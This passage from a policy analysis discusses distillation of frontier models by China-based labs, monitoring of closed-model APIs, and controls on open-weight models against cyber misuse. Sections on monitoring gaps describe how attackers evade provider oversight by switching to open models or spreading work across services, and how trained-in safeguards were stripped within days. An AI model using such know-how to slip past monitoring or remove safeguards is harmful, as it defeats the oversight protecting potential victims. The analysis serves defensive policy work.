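*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of the China-based companies it covers. It names six, including Z.ai, which Anthropic's earlier accusation did not name, and Moonshot, which OpenAI has also accused of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The agencies say DeepSeek used distillation campaigns to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's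 statement to its *Nature* referees.

*China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) argues mainly from the companies' behavior that distillation is useful, since well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into it if it weren't worthwhile. It also cites Lambert's estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. It says a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times as much. That is still a lot of text, but the quantity alone doesn't show how much a model learned from it.

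Others consider distillation useful but secondary. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks output from frontier models gives a developer a good start in teaching a model to reason, but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She pointed to their own innovation and other ways of acquiring trade secrets.

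Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that losing access would temporarily set back some companies and hurt independent ones most, because large technology firms have plenty of their own data. If he is right, hiding reasoning traces could affect cyber capability more than Chinese AI in general, because the strongest open-weight cyber models of 2026 came from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are all independent.

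Xu also warns, as Lambert relays in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, that cutting companies off from distillation could make them stronger competitors in the long term. Companies that can rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The same concern applies to US proposals to restrict distillation by Chinese developers.

The most direct way to measure how much a model gained from closed models' output would be to train it twice, with and without that output. The Center for a New American Security explains that nobody outside the companies can do this for a leading model, because outsiders lack the base model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also can't infer the gain from a model's strengths. A model that does well at coding and worse at abstract puzzles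 may have learned coding from a competitor's model, or its developer may have spent more on coding.

GLM-5.3's development suggests that hiding traces would slow a strong developer but not stop it. Z.ai attributes the model's new security skill to practice in simulated workspaces, which doesn't require another company's traces. Student models can also learn from the summaries that closed developers still show. The controls also have to work against every capable developer, because once one publishes a strong model, the others can learn from it freely. Lambert notes that even Nvidia distilled its recent Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones.

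A developer might also show reasoning traces but make them less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose a teacher's tokens so that students learn less from its traces. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on these traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. Customers could still read the reasoning, but the method wouldn't affect anyone using an open-weight teacher, since they could sample its tokens in the ordinary way.

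### What monitoring can still reveal

The developer of a closed model can learn about attacks when people try to use its service to carry them out. According to the Center for a New American Security, the developer can see the requests sent through its API, the customer's identity and payment details, where the traffic comes from, and how the account is used over time. It can use this information to ban accounts, warn victims and find out which parts of an attack people want AI to do. The reports on distillation campaigns came from this kind of monitoring.

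Monitoring remains useful after an open model catches up, because some attackers will keep using closed models. A closed model may be cheaper than running a huge open one privately, or attackers may not realize how much the provider can see. Anyone who wants more skill than the best open-weight model offers has to use a closed one.

Evidence from API monitoring becomes harder to interpret once attackers can switch to a strong open model. Careful attackers have the most reason to switch, so those who remain are likely to be less careful and perhaps less capable. If a company detected half as many attackers after GLM-5.3's release, there might be half as many attacks, or half of the attackers might have switched. Monitoring can still show that particular kinds of misuse are happening, but failing to detect one would be weak evidence that it isn't happening.

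Monitoring has gaps even for closed models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share it with Anthropic. An attacker who spreads work over several services leaves each with only part of the record.

### Control points outside closed APIs

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control before publication, when it can test the model, give defenders early access, and delay the weights or keep them private. Z.ai waited two weeks, the average time maintainers took to write a patch for a flaw found by Mythos Preview, which left no time for users to install it. A two-month delay would have allowed time to write and install patches. But a delay by one company helps only until another publishes a comparable model, and governments have done little to coordinate such decisions. According to The Next Web, the White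 House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but not open ones.

After a model's weights are published, hosting services can still apply many of the same controls as a closed developer, such as vetting users, screening requests and closing accounts. Most users of a model as large as GLM-5.3 will rent access from a host. Epoch AI's researchers attacked Firefox through a paid API, so a host could in principle have noticed. OpenAI proposed in its October policy blueprint that governments require hosting services to secure the systems they control. Such rules would reach many users who have no servers of their own, but not those who choose a host in a country without the rules.

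Hosts can add safeguards that don't depend on the model. For example, Mistral, a French AI company, released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a classifier gives a hosted service useful protection, but someone who runs the main model privately can leave it out.

Hardware limits who can do that. Even a compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs an expensive workstation, which a criminal group or a government can afford but a teenager with a gaming card can't. The lag is therefore about four months for attackers who can run the largest open-weight models, and perhaps ten to twelve for those limited to one consumer graphics card. That is the difference between the first and last rows of the table in the model of lag and repair time. A successful cascade would narrow this gap by giving small models more of a large model's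 skill.

Safeguards trained into the weights last only until someone decides to remove them, which took at most eight days for GLM-5.3-Flash. Distillation can also fail to carry refusals over to the new model, as happened with the OpenThinker models. Built-in refusals may stop casual misuse by people who run the model unmodified, but they add little time to the buffer.

Faster patching works no matter which model an attacker uses. Anthropic advises developers to release fixes more often and make updates easier to install, and it advises network operators to test and deploy them sooner. It also recommends measures that help before a patch exists, such as two-factor authentication and detailed logs. Some large companies have sped up. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle reported finding and fixing flaws several times faster than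 before.

In the simple model, cutting repair time by a month gives defenders as much extra search time as lengthening the lag by a month. With a four-month lag, cutting repair from two months to one raises the share of flaws fixed in time from 50% to 75%, while keeping repair at two months and lengthening the lag to five raises it only to 60%. Repair capacity matters as much as speed. If open-source maintainers could handle 200 of Anthropic's reports a month instead of 100, a four-month lag would protect users from about 500 flaws, nearly as many as a seven-month lag at the present pace. The extra capacity would still help when the next open-weight model arrived, but a delay in publishing this one would have ended by then.
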